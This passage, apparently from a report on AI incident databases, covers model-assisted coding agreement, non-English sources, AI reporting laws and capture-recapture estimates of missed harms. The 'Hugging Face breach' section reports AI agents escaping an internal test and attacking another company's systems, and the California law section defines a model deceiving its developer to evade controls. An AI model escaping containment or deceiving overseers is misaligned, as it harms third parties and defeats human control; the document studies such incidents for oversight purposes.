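*What Comes After Harm?* (2025) did this for 1,060 AIAAIC incidents, using OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to identify what people had done to repair each harm and which groups were involved. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) used a model to identify the work tasks in which AI had failed. Mengesha and colleagues tested how well Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older, small model, could judge whether AIID's incidents matched two of their monitoring questions. The table lists these results with those of the studies already described. Only figures in the same row are comparable, because the tasks and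 measures differ.

| Source | What the coders labelled | Agreement between humans | Agreement of model with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When AI Fails, What's Next?* | Types of response | Kappa 0.76 | Kappa 0.84 and 0.88 |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Injuries from self-driving vehicles | Kappa 0.56 | Kappa 0.69 |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Harm from chatbots | Kappa 0.68 | Kappa 0.81 |
| *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* | Work tasks | Kappa 0.89 | Kappa 0.76, then 0.97 |
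| *What Comes After Harm?* | Actions to repair harm | 93% | 87% |
| *What Comes After Harm?* | Groups involved | 90% | 79% |
| Bieringer and colleagues | Details of security incidents | Jaccard 0.71 | Jaccard about 0.55 |
| *Whose Risks Count?* | Risk type, victims and companies | One human coder | Kappa 0.92 |

In the first three rows, agreement between the model and human coders was higher than agreement among the human coders. Mengesha and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because they had only three to six pairs of human coders per question. One person's labels on chatbots also matched the model's exactly, possibly after that person had seen them. Bieringer and colleagues found much weaker agreement with ChatGPT and recommend using models only to support human coders. Newer models would probably do better than the version they tested.

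A retest needs new records, as the study of work tasks illustrates. The researchers compared the model's labels with their own on 100 incidents, refined its instructions and ran it again on the same 100. Kappa rose from 0.76 to 0.97. Some of the gain may be real, but the new instructions could also be tailored to those incidents. A kappa from 100 new incidents would show how well the model codes the rest.

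The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* page says its model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. The article with the details has not been published yet, and the page advises treating patterns in the data as indicative. It would help users to check that article for agreement on each kind of harm, since an average over 13 kinds can hide poor agreement on a rare one.

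#### Agreement and correctness

A model can agree with people and still be wrong. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) points out that if one human coder's labels count as the truth, kappa equals the model's accuracy corrected for chance. The model's apparent accuracy therefore depends on which coder is the standard. For conflict of interest protections, the model in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* had a kappa of 0.21 (almost useless) against annotator 1 and 0.85 (very good) against annotator 2. The scores don't show which annotator was right.

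Agreement between models is even weaker evidence. In *Whose Risks Count?*, two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, coded the same 10% of incidents. Over three runs, their kappa was 0.88 to 0.90 for the type of risk, but only 0.66 to 0.84 for the organisation that deployed the system. Models from one company probably share much of their training, so they may also share mistakes. The comparison with a human coder on 100 incidents is more reassuring, though the paper lists misreading by the models as a limitation.

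Lambros and Wilson used models from three developers (Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and DeepSeek) and treated agreement among all three as a sign of confidence. This is a sensible way to find doubtful records for a person to read, but it misses errors that all three models share.

Suppose three models each get 10% of yes-or-no labels wrong. If their errors are independent, all three agree on 73% of records and are all wrong on only 0.1%. Now suppose every model gets the same 8% of records wrong, for instance because the articles use a misleading term, and their other errors are independent. Each model is still wrong 10% of the time, but all three now agree on 94% of records and are all wrong on 8%. Agreement is higher because the models share more mistakes.

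Testing whether labels are correct requires evidence from outside the coding exercise. Court judgments and regulators' findings can establish who deployed a system or whether anyone was injured, so researchers could compare a model's labels with these findings for a sample of incidents. Some labels can't be checked this way, and for them the best available standard is a written rule that several qualified people have applied independently.

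Different definitions can also produce different totals for the same company, even when each is applied consistently. *Whose Risks Count?* follows the EU AI Act's definition of a deployer, while AIID lists the hackers who exploited one of Meta's AI systems as deployers alongside Meta.

#### Accuracy on translated and non-English reports

The table does not give separate scores for English reports and reports in other languages. This is a serious gap, because a model that codes English reports well could do much worse in other languages, and the average would hardly show it if most of the sample was in English.

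*When AI Fails, What's Next?* gives some evidence that the problem is real. A language model extracted the responses to each incident from a news article as short English statements before labelling them. A second model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared 375 of these statements with the original articles and judged 325 (86.7%) to be faithful. The errors were concentrated in articles that weren't in English. Most were dropped hedges or attributions, which could turn "the company said it had removed the video" into "the company removed the video".

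The two annotators saw only the extracted statements, so they could agree perfectly about a statement that misrepresented a Portuguese article. Their kappa doesn't measure such errors. The check on the statements also relied on a language model, which might misread the same articles.

Differences in a model's accuracy between languages can look like differences in harm. Suppose 1% of reports in each of two languages concern a certain harm, and the model finds 90% of them in both. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other reports in the first language and 5% in the second, the recorded shares will be 1.9% and 5.9%, and the harm will appear about three times as common in the second language.

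A direct test would take about 200 reports in each language. A fluent reader who knows the country would code the originals, and a second person would code machine translations of the same reports. The model would code both versions. If the model's labels change between the original and the translation, the translation is probably losing information. If they stay the same but differ from the fluent reader's, the model may lack local knowledge, or the rules may not fit the country. That sample would usually be large enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%.

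## Adding sources beyond English-language news

Accurate coding of Hindi or Portuguese reports helps only if the database contains some. Searching in more languages can add some, but many harms never reach a newspaper in any language. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters where harms can drop out, and an extra source is worth adding only if it helps at the filter where the harm was lost. The table matches eight possible additions to these filters.

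| Addition | Filter it helps with | What it can reveal | Who it still misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native-language search | Capture | Local stories that no English outlet ran | People whose case no outlet covered | Fluent searchers |
| Machine translation | Capture | Stories in languages the editors can't read | Speakers of languages that software translates badly | Fluent readers to check it |
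| Local reporters and civil society | Detection, attribution | Patterns across many small complaints | People outside their networks | Salaries, for years |
| Court and regulator records | Disclosure, capture | Tested findings about who did what | People who can't sue or complain | Legal skill, long delays |
| Surveys of affected people | Disclosure | Harms that victims never reported | People who don't know AI harmed them | Thousands of interviews per country |
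| Company data | Detection, recording | The scale of a harm across millions of uses | Users of companies that don't look or don't publish | Access, and someone to audit the figures |
| Confidential reporting | Disclosure | Near misses and failures that staff know about | People harmed where no insider speaks up | Legal protection and a trusted host |
| Mandatory reporting | Disclosure | Causes and the order of events | Anyone harmed below the legal threshold | Legislation and enforcement staff |

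A few hours of searching in Hindi would be enough to find a voice-clone fraud that a Hindi city paper reported. Searching in another language would not uncover the lender whose model penalised certain postcodes, because no journalist wrote about it, but a regulator that compared loan decisions across postcodes might.

### What the trackers have added so far

AIID has gone furthest, accepting reports in 133 languages since 2022. Its interface launched in only English and Spanish because, McGregor and Varela explain, the project had collaborators who could correct bad Spanish and didn't trust the weakest translations. Even between Spanish and English, the output was "interpretable, but awkward and inconsistent". They also describe a phone app that turned the title of a book by Korea's first culture minister into a sexual insult, probably because it was translating a short phrase with no context.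 Headlines are also short and give little context, so editors shouldn't reject a report on its translated headline alone.

McGregor and Varela recommend labelling machine translations, linking to the original, letting readers correct errors, testing each language pair before release, and recruiting people who can interpret doubtful passages. The last two are the most expensive, and they are hardest to arrange for languages such as Twi or Oromo, where machine translation is probably least reliable.

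AIID's editors also scan African news sites and fact-checking services, but the African records are still mostly about deepfakes, scams and fraud. Iradukunda suggests that these are easier to discover than diffuse harms or harms inside institutions. Fact-checkers look for false content, so scanning their sites will mostly add more cases of these kinds. Iradukunda wants funders to support local researchers, journalists and civil society groups that can detect harms as they occur, and invites them to submit cases to AIID. This costs far more than scanning websites, but someone who collects borrowers' complaints for a year may notice a pattern that no single borrower could see.

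The OECD plans to add public submissions, court rulings and regulators' decisions to AIM but has not yet done so. The submissions are to follow the OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*, which should at least make them comparable with one another.

A UN-led reporting process is further off and remains only a proposal. Agarwal and Nene suggested that UN bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) help countries agree on standard protocols for reporting AI incidents, with priority for including developing countries. More reporters would help AIID, which relies on a few prolific submitters, but a protocol doesn't give anyone a reason to report.

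Agarwal and Nene also recommend legal duties for particular sectors, which might add sources beyond English-language news. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) applies this idea to India, which had no general AI law, by proposing to add AI incidents to the existing telecoms rules. That would cover only one sector, but the regulator already exists.

### Sources that don't depend on journalists

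Court records are valuable because an opponent has had the chance to dispute them, but they arrive late and come only from people who could bring a case. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* covers 1,331 incidents involving children, all reported by journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms. None includes a child's own account, and adding more official sources such as court records would not fill that gap.

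Surveys ask the people affected, but a few wrong answers can distort their estimates of rare harms. Suppose 20 of 2,000 respondents say they lost money to a cloned voice. That is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6% to 1.5%. If one respondent in 200 wrongly said yes, because they misunderstood the question or mistook a human impersonator for AI, 10 of the 20 reports would be false. A good questionnaire therefore asks everyone who says yes what happened, when, and how they knew AI was involved.

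Company data can show how large a harm is, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that the numbers of account bans and reports of child abuse material also depend on how much a company spends on detection. If a company has 10,000 abusive accounts and finds 10% of them, it bans 1,000. Better software that finds 20% would double the bans with no change in abuse. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, several users may report the same thing, so the number of notices can overstate the number of problems.

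Company filings can leave out even a major developer. *Whose Risks Count?* had to exclude OpenAI, which wasn't registered with the SEC, although the trackers linked it to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

Aviation has long used confidential reporting. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a dataset of aviation accidents, cites interviews in which pilots working in Greece gave fear of blame, stigma and career damage as reasons not to report. It also cites American research in which rises in accidents helped predict later rises in voluntary reports. Reports can therefore jump after a well-known crash even if safety has not declined.

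AI companies also fear lawsuits. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that reports become more sensitive as they become more useful. In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary practices for sharing incidents and near misses. The practices apply to training and testing advanced AI agents, so they wouldn't bring in reports from hospitals or lenders.

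### What the reporting laws require

A legal duty to report incidents can produce facts that journalists rarely get. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that a draft EU code of practice asked developers for the chain of events behind a serious incident and an analysis of its root cause. By contrast, when a chatbot made offensive remarks about minorities, AIID's public records supported only the label "distributional bias", which explains little about the cause.

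The table covers four laws. It draws on the European Commission's *Article 73*, AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025) and the Illinois Senate's version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). For New York's RAISE Act, it relies on two law firms' summaries, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The EU dates come from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

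| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | In effect from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of "high-risk" systems on the EU market | Death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread breaches | December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
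| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models (the most advanced ones) | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | January 2027 |

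The EU rule covers the widest range of harms. It counts most credit scoring as high-risk, so a European lender might have to report a model that used postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity. But the reporting deadline runs from the day the provider or user of the system becomes aware of the incident, so the law helps with disclosure but does much less for harms that nobody has detected.

For AI in medical devices, Article 73 of the AI Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because other EU rules already cover injuries. An analyst who looked only at these reports could conclude that medical AI hardly ever injures patients.

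The American laws are much narrower. California's definition of a critical safety incident has four parts:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

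A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. It would take 500,000 frauds the size of the one in Indore to cause $1 billion in losses, and those would be separate incidents.

The laws in New York and Illinois add little variety. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the definitions of catastrophic risk in California, New York and Illinois virtually identical, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's statement of intent almost word for word. The main differences are in how quickly developers must report incidents and who can see the reports. According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, developers in New York must report whenever they reasonably believe an incident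 has occurred, and access to the reports is wider than in California.

Members of the public can submit reports too, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page already links to a portal for them. But under SB 53, officials "may" review the public's reports, while they must review those from developers.

Researchers will see very little of this material. California and Illinois exempt the reports from public records requests, and CalMatters (2025) reports that even the copies shared with California's legislators may omit trade secrets. The public will get a yearly summary of anonymised, combined figures, starting in 2027 in California and by January 2029 in Illinois. People outside government won't be able to match those figures to entries in AIID, so they won't be able to tell which incidents are new.

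#### The Hugging Face breach

In summer 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. It was the first AI cyberattack of its kind that a company had disclosed in the United States. Yet a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The public learned the details from OpenAI and from outside investigators whose access OpenAI had limited. The law didn't cover similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta either.

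GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that OpenAI did notify EU authorities. The EU has separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says these rules set a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches and a 15-day deadline for serious harm to mental or physical health. The rules could cover some chatbot harms that the American laws leave out.

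California's first summary could therefore list no critical safety incidents for a year that included the Hugging Face breach. A zero might also mean that companies aren't reporting incidents. In August, the chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

Official reports are incomplete even in aviation, which has an old and well-funded system for investigating accidents. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* cites a finding that only 57% of 269 commercial air accidents from 2018 to 2023 had a published final report, partly because some countries lacked the capacity to investigate. If AI reporting follows the same pattern, the countries with the fewest records now will also have the fewest official reports.

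#### Reporting beyond frontier developers

In a September 2026 brief, GovAI recommends extending the duty to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. The extended duty would have covered the Hugging Face breach. It wouldn't cover harm from ordinary AI systems used by organisations such as hospitals, schools and welfare offices, and most uses of AI are of this kind.

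Matias and Zhang (2026) go further in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, their October response to the New York law. They propose judging risk by how independently a system acts, where it operates and which tools it can use, instead of by the computing power used to train it. They would also spread reporting across everyone who supplies or deploys the system, which they argue is necessary because a developer often can't observe what happens once people have downloaded its model. They want reporting to be cheaper and to follow common standards, which don't yet exist.

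Adding sources beyond English-language news seems likely to improve coverage, but it would also produce more duplicates. A model's developer, the firm that built a product on it and the hospital that bought the product might all report the same injury. Regulators would need to give each incident a number from the start, to be used in every report about it.

### The skew in AI search

Chatbots that search the web tend to point analysts to the outlets the trackers already use, which limits their value for finding cases in many languages. Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, examined how often five AI systems cited 4,584 news sites. English-facing outlets were 26.8% of the sites and had 40.1% of the web traffic, but they received 61.9% of the citations. For the same amount of traffic, they got about 2.4 times as many citations as the other outlets. Part of this skew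 may come from the questions, which were mostly in English, but an analyst who also searches in English would probably get similarly skewed results.

Asking in the local language brings up many more local sources. *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?* (2026) studied the AI summaries that appear above search results for health questions. When the questions were in English, local institutions supplied 16.6% of the citations in Japan and 2.7% in South Korea. When they were in the local language, the shares rose to about 58% and 36%. The gain could be smaller for incident searches, where the local sources are newspapers rather than health institutions.

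Adding sources beyond English-language news doesn't always help. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that for news questions in Hindi, chatbots cited the English Wikipedia more than any Hindi outlet. In a second dataset, Carragher found that when people asked in their country's own language, 16.7% of citations to that country's outlets went to state-controlled media, compared with 6.0% for questions in English. Russia and China accounted for most of the difference. State-controlled outlets are likely to be a poor source on harms from their own government's AI.

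An AI search can also fail without warning. *Sources of Truth* (2026) tested mental health questions in seven languages and found that ChatGPT gave an average of 17.5 sources in English and 4.3 in Twi, a language of Ghana. A third of its Twi answers had no sources. Perplexity, another AI search tool, gave roughly the same number of sources in every language. When an AI search returns nothing for a country, the cause may therefore be the tool rather than a lack of sources from that country.

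The search tool also limits which parts of the web a search reaches. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) found that Chinese AI search platforms rarely cited the English-language sites it examined, apart from technical ones. A search for Chinese cases should therefore use at least one Chinese platform as well as a Western one. In any country, AI search is best for suggesting search terms and leads, and a person should then open the original article.

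### A search plan for one harm in three countries

Suppose an analyst wants to know how many voice-clone frauds the trackers miss in India, Brazil and Kenya. The plan below takes one person about 150 hours, or four weeks.

1. **Fix the question and the effort.** The question could be: who lost money in 2025 to a caller using a cloned voice? Spend 40 hours on each country. This makes the effort equal but not the coverage, since India has about 25 times as many people as Kenya.
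2. **Get the search terms from local people.** Ask two fluent speakers which words victims and police use. Examples are "nakli awaaz" (fake voice) in Hindi, "golpe da voz clonada" (cloned-voice scam) in Portuguese and "sauti bandia" (fake voice) in Swahili. Include some phrases that don't mention AI. State which languages the search left out, because Hindi and English alone would miss papers in Tamil and Bengali.
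3. **Divide the hours among sources in advance.** In every ten hours, spend four on local news, two on police, court and regulators' records, two on fact-checkers and consumer groups, and two talking to local reporters. If the best sources all come first, the later hours will look less productive than they should.
4. **Log every search, including the empty ones.** Record the date, tool, language, exact words, source and years covered. When a search finds nothing, look up a story that the source certainly published. If that doesn't appear either, mark the search as failed, not empty.
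5. **Pay for local review.** Two people from each country, who took no part in the search, should spend five hours each reading the accepted cases and 20 rejected ones. They can catch mistranslations and duplicates, and name sources that the search should have included. Remove victims' names first.

The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| | India | Brazil | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
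| Cases found in hours 1–10 | 9 | 11 | 4 |
| Hours 11–20 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Hours 21–30 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Hours 31–40 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 34 | 21 | 7 |
| Of these, already in AIID or AIM | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Failed searches | 4 of 60 | 6 of 60 | 27 of 60 |

The trackers had only six of the 62 cases, or about 10%. This is the most useful result, and it holds even if the three searches were not equally complete.

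The country totals are harder to compare. In India, the last ten hours of searching produced almost as many cases as the first ten, so the total of 34 mainly reflects when the analyst stopped. In Brazil, the search had almost stopped finding new cases, which suggests that the same terms would find few more in these sources. Kenya's search stopped finding new cases too, but almost half of the searches there failed. Without the log, a reader would probably take Kenya's seven cases as a sign that the country has little voice-clone fraud.

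### Keeping old and new counts comparable

Adding sources breaks a time series, because the count rises even if harm doesn't. The usual fix is a parallel run, in which the tracker collects records by both the old and new methods over the same months and measures the difference.

Suppose a tracker finds 40 incidents a month in English-language news. It adds Hindi and Portuguese sources and runs both methods for a year. The old method still finds 40 a month, and the expanded one finds 60, or 1.5 times as many. The next year, the expanded method finds 75 a month. Comparing 75 with the old 40 would give a rise of 88%, but dividing 75 by 1.5 gives 50 on the old scale, so the comparable rise is 25%.

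A parallel run of a few months may be too short. If three months of data contain 120 incidents found by the old method and 60 extra ones, chance alone could put the factor between about 1.4 and 1.7. A full year narrows that range to about 1.4 to 1.6 and also covers seasonal events such as elections and tax deadlines.

A single factor can mislead if the new sources add proportionally more cases for some countries or kinds of harm than for others. In this example, the factor might be 4 for India and 1.05 for the United States. If Indian cases grew faster than American ones, dividing the total by the single factor of 1.5 would overstate the rise that the old sources alone would have shown. Each large country and kind of harm needs its own factor, although small groups will have too few records to estimate one.

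In the first months after new sources are added, editors will also find many old cases, as they did in Kosovo. Charting incidents by the date of harm keeps these out of the current year's count. To compare years fairly, the chart should include only incidents added to the database within, say, six months of happening.

Re-annotating old records, as the OECD is doing for AIM, isn't enough when a tracker adds new sources. The tracker would also have to search those sources' archives, which may not go back far for small local papers.

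The easiest safeguard is to tag every record with all the sources that reported it. Analysts can then chart incidents reported in English-language news separately from the full count for as long as the tracker runs, provided the editors keep searching those sources as thoroughly as before.

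## Estimating what is still missing and correcting the counts

If a tracker lists every source that reported each harm, an analyst can use the overlap between sources to estimate how many harms none of them reported. Ecologists use this technique, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish in a lake, mark and release them, then catch another batch. If 30% of the new batch have marks, the marked fish are probably about 30% of all the fish in the lake.

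Two incomplete lists of incidents can replace the two catches. Suppose list A has 200 incidents, list B has 150, and 60 are on both. List B then contains 30% of the incidents on list A. If it contains 30% of all incidents too, the total is 150 / 0.30, or

(200 × 150) / 60 = 500.

The two lists contain 290 different incidents (200 + 150 − 60), which leaves 210 of the estimated 500 on neither. Allowing for chance, the 95% interval for the total is roughly 420 to 580.

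A quicker way to get the 210 is to multiply the 140 incidents found only on A by the 90 found only on B, then divide by the 60 found on both. In the invented search for voice-clone fraud in Indore, 33 cases appeared only in local papers, two only in national ones and seven in both, so the same rule gives about nine missed cases (33 × 2 / 7).

### A real estimate with a news-based list

Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics*, applied the method to people killed by US police in 2015. One list was The Counted, which the Guardian compiled almost entirely from news reports, and the other came from death certificates. They put the number of deaths at 599 only in The Counted, 36 only in the death certificate data and 487 in both. That implies 44 deaths on neither list (599 × 36 / 487) and 1,166 in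 total. The news-based list included 93% of that total and the official statistics included 45%.

So a list built from news reports can be nearly complete when the harm is a death, happens in public and has an obvious cause, but few AI harms fit that description.

Nobody seems to have published a capture-recapture estimate for AI incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* matched records across AIID, AIAAIC and AIM, which is much of the work such an estimate requires, but it didn't estimate how many incidents all three databases had missed.

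*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) is a close model for such an estimate. It uses several reporting systems to estimate, for each group of incidents, how many went unrecorded and how many people died in those. AI incidents need the same treatment because a single database entry can represent one victim or thousands.

### What the estimate assumes

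The calculation is only as good as four assumptions:

- Both lists cover the same harms, places and dates. Feldman and colleagues had to drop cases from The Counted that didn't fit the official definition.
- The analyst can tell when two records describe the same incident.
- The lists are independent, so being on one doesn't make an incident more or less likely to be on the other.
- All the harms have a similar chance of being recorded. It is enough if this is true of one of the two lists, provided the lists are otherwise independent.

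The last assumption is the least likely to hold for AI harms. Suppose 2,500 harms occurred, but 2,000 of them were like the postcode penalties in the lender's credit model, which no victim noticed and no journalist wrote about. Those 2,000 could never appear on either list. Each of the other 500 had a 40% chance of being on list A and, independently, a 30% chance of being on list B. On average, list A would have 200 incidents and list B would have 150, with 500 × 0.40 × 0.30 = 60 on both.

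The lists are the same as before, so the estimate is still 500. That is correct for the harms that could have been recorded, but 2,210 harms are actually on neither list, not the estimated 210. Nothing in the lists would reveal the mistake, and the interval of 420 to 580 would look reassuringly narrow.

Even a small chance of recording the hidden harms barely improves the estimate. If each of the 2,000 hidden harms had a 1% chance of being on each list, the lists would grow to about 220 and 170 but still have only about 60 harms in common. The estimate would rise to about 620, a quarter of the true total.

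### Why AIID and AIM make a poor pair

AIM and AIID both rely on the press, and Mengesha and colleagues think their sources probably overlap substantially. Both lists are therefore likely to include incidents that make headlines and miss those that no newspaper covers. As a result, they share a large proportion of their incidents, which makes the estimated total too low.

*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of disease surveillance, describes the same problem in hospitals. The doctors who code a patient's diagnosis often also notify the disease registers, so the same cases tend to appear in both sources.

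Dependence can also make the estimate too high. AIID's editors look for African stories that the international press has ignored, which would reduce the overlap with AIM. The shared news coverage probably has the stronger effect, but nobody has measured either.

The French review recommends at least three sources, because an analyst can't tell from two lists alone how strongly they depend on each other. With a third list, the analyst can check whether the first two overlap more among its incidents than they would if they were independent. AIAAIC would be a weak third list because it also relies heavily on the press. The MIT AI Incident Tracker would be useless because it copies AIID's records, so every incident in it would match one in AIID and the formula would imply that AIID had missed nothing.

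It would be better to merge the news-based trackers into one list and compare it with a source that doesn't depend on journalists, such as consumer complaints or regulators' crash reports. *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* took this approach to whooping cough, combining all its administrative data into a single source because those records were expected to be dependent on one another. It also used a formula that gives a lower bound on the total. An estimate for AI harms should probably be a lower bound too.

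#### Matching errors and duplicates

Mistakes in matching can change the estimate as much as dependence does. The table shows their effect on the example.

| Problem | List A | List B | Matches | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 150 | 60 | 500 |
| The analyst misses 15 true matches | 200 | 150 | 45 | 667 |
| The analyst makes 15 false matches | 200 | 150 | 75 | 400 |
| List B has 75 duplicate rows, which match nothing | 200 | 225 | 60 | 750 |

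AIM's many duplicates make the last row a serious concern. They would push the estimate up, and the shared news sources would push it down. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

*Whose Risks Count?* shows how hard the matching is. Its software joined records that cited the same article or the same AIID entry. Otherwise, it grouped records with similar text and dates within 45 days of each other, and the researchers used a language model to decide which ones described the same incident. But where both dates were known, the median gap between the start of a harm and the date on its record was 117 days. If one database dates a case by the harm and another by the news coverage, the two records could easily fall outside the 45-day window.

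The language model also had instructions to keep records separate when in doubt, because deleting an incident through a false match is worse than leaving a duplicate. That rule is sensible for building a dataset, but in capture-recapture it would inflate the estimated total. *Invasive Pneumococcal Disease in Tuscany Region, Italy, 2016–2017* warns that its own cautious matching rules could have had this effect.

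An analyst who suspects missed matches can at least show how much they affect the estimate. *Estimating annual deaths from stroke in adults under 70 years of age* compared two lists of deaths in Freetown, Sierra Leone, where spellings of names and reported ages varied a lot. It presents an estimate adjusted for missed matches, using a rate it calls arbitrary.

### Reweighting by region or sector

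Reweighting corrects the mix of records instead of estimating a total from their overlap. The analyst divides the records into groups, such as regions or sectors, and divides each group's count by its inclusion probability. Here is an example with invented figures:

| Region | Records | Inclusion probability | Estimated harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 800 | 10% | 8,000 |
| East | 180 | 3% | 6,000 |
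| South | 20 | 0.5% | 4,000 |
| West | 0 | Unknown | 0 |

The North has 80% of the records but only 44% of the estimated harms. The South goes from 2% to 22%.

Weighting leaves the West at zero, because zero divided by any probability is zero. Yet if the inclusion probability there was 0.1%, having no records would be compatible with nearly 3,000 harms. The analyst therefore has to find some cases, borrow an estimate from a similar region and say so, or leave the West out of the total and label the total incomplete.

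The same problem is less obvious in the South. If all 20 of its records are deepfake scams, reweighting turns them into 4,000 deepfake scams and still shows no errors in welfare or lending. Reweighting assumes that, within each group, the recorded harms resemble the unrecorded ones.

Small groups also make the result unstable. Each of the South's records stands for 200 harms, so one duplicate adds 200 to the total. Even if the 0.5% were exactly right, the 95% interval from chance alone would be about 2,400 to 6,200 harms. The real uncertainty is probably larger. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* notes that a single product can generate many incidents, and 20 records about one product are less informative than records of 20 separate failures.

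#### Choosing the groups and the weights

The groups should be narrow enough that harms within each have a similar chance of being recorded. *Incidence of bacterial meningitis (2001–2005) in Lazio, Italy* grouped cases this way, but by only one patient characteristic at a time, because combining characteristics would have left too few cases in each group. With AI incidents, combining even two characteristics causes this problem. Sorting AIID's roughly 1,600 incidents by 190 countries and ten kinds of harm would create 1,900 groups, most of them empty.

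Applying a single weight to every count is simpler but can leave the skew in place. Death certificates identified 45% of US police killings, so multiplying the official count by 2.2 would give about the right national total. But Feldman and colleagues found that the odds of a death being missing from the official count were about ten times as high in the poorest fifth of counties as in the richest, with a wide interval of 2.4 to 43. The adjusted count would therefore still be too low in poor counties.

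The inclusion probabilities used to set the weights are more useful if they come from outside evidence, such as a survey that counts victims directly or a register that companies must report to. Weighting the records so that each region's share matches its share of AI users assumes that the rate of harm per user is the same everywhere, so an analyst who did this couldn't use the results to compare rates between regions.

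### When to give a range

A range is more defensible than a single number whenever the answer depends on something nobody has measured. For the two lists, that is how strongly they depend on each other. The usual measure is an odds ratio, which shows how many times higher an incident's odds of being on list B are if it is on list A. The number on neither list is 210 multiplied by this ratio:

| Assumption | On neither list | Total |
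|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio of 0.5 (A and B tend to have different incidents) | 105 | 395 |
| Odds ratio of 1 (independent) | 210 | 500 |
| Odds ratio of 3 | 630 | 920 |
| Odds ratio of 5 | 1,050 | 1,340 |

An analyst could report that at least 290 incidents occurred, that the total is about 500 if the lists are independent, and that it could exceed 1,300 if both rely heavily on the same press coverage. The minimum of 290 depends only on the records being true and the matching being right. The lists cannot put an upper limit on harms that could never enter either one, so the analyst should state which kinds of harm the range covers.

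This is more informative than the statistical interval, which allows only for chance. Feldman and colleagues' interval for police killings in 2015 ran from 1,153 to 1,184. Their *Correction* (2017) cites an estimate of 1,250 a year by Lum and Ball, who used different data and adjusted for dependence between their lists. That estimate is well above the interval, though an annual average needn't equal the figure for a single year.

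A wide range can still be enough to make a decision. If a fraud helpline is worth funding for 400 victims a year, it is worth funding whether the true number is 500 or 1,300. If the right decision depends on where in the range the true number falls, the next step is to collect better data, because picking the midpoint would only hide the uncertainty.

### Separating harm from exposure

Even a perfect count of harms can't show whether AI is becoming more dangerous, because a rise could come from people using it more. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, points out that self-driving cars are a rare case where exposure can easily be measured in miles driven. Nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI influences, even though nearly all large American companies use software to track applicants.

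The choice of exposure measure can also change the conclusion. For AI in hospitals, Santoro lists three candidates: every output a model produces, every decision in which a clinician responds to a recommendation, and every patient visit in which an AI system is active. Suppose a hospital continues to have ten injuries a year from 5,000 such visits while its software goes from 100 outputs per visit to 200. The injury rate per output halves, although patients are no safer.

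Mengesha and colleagues offer the most complete procedure so far for keeping harm and exposure apart. It compares two periods in five steps:

1. **Ask a precise question.** It names the subject, opportunity for harm, risk event and time frame (SORT), as the question about voice-clone fraud in Indore did.
2. **Estimate harm and exposure separately** for each period. Incident databases supply a minimum for harm, and other sources supply the main estimates.
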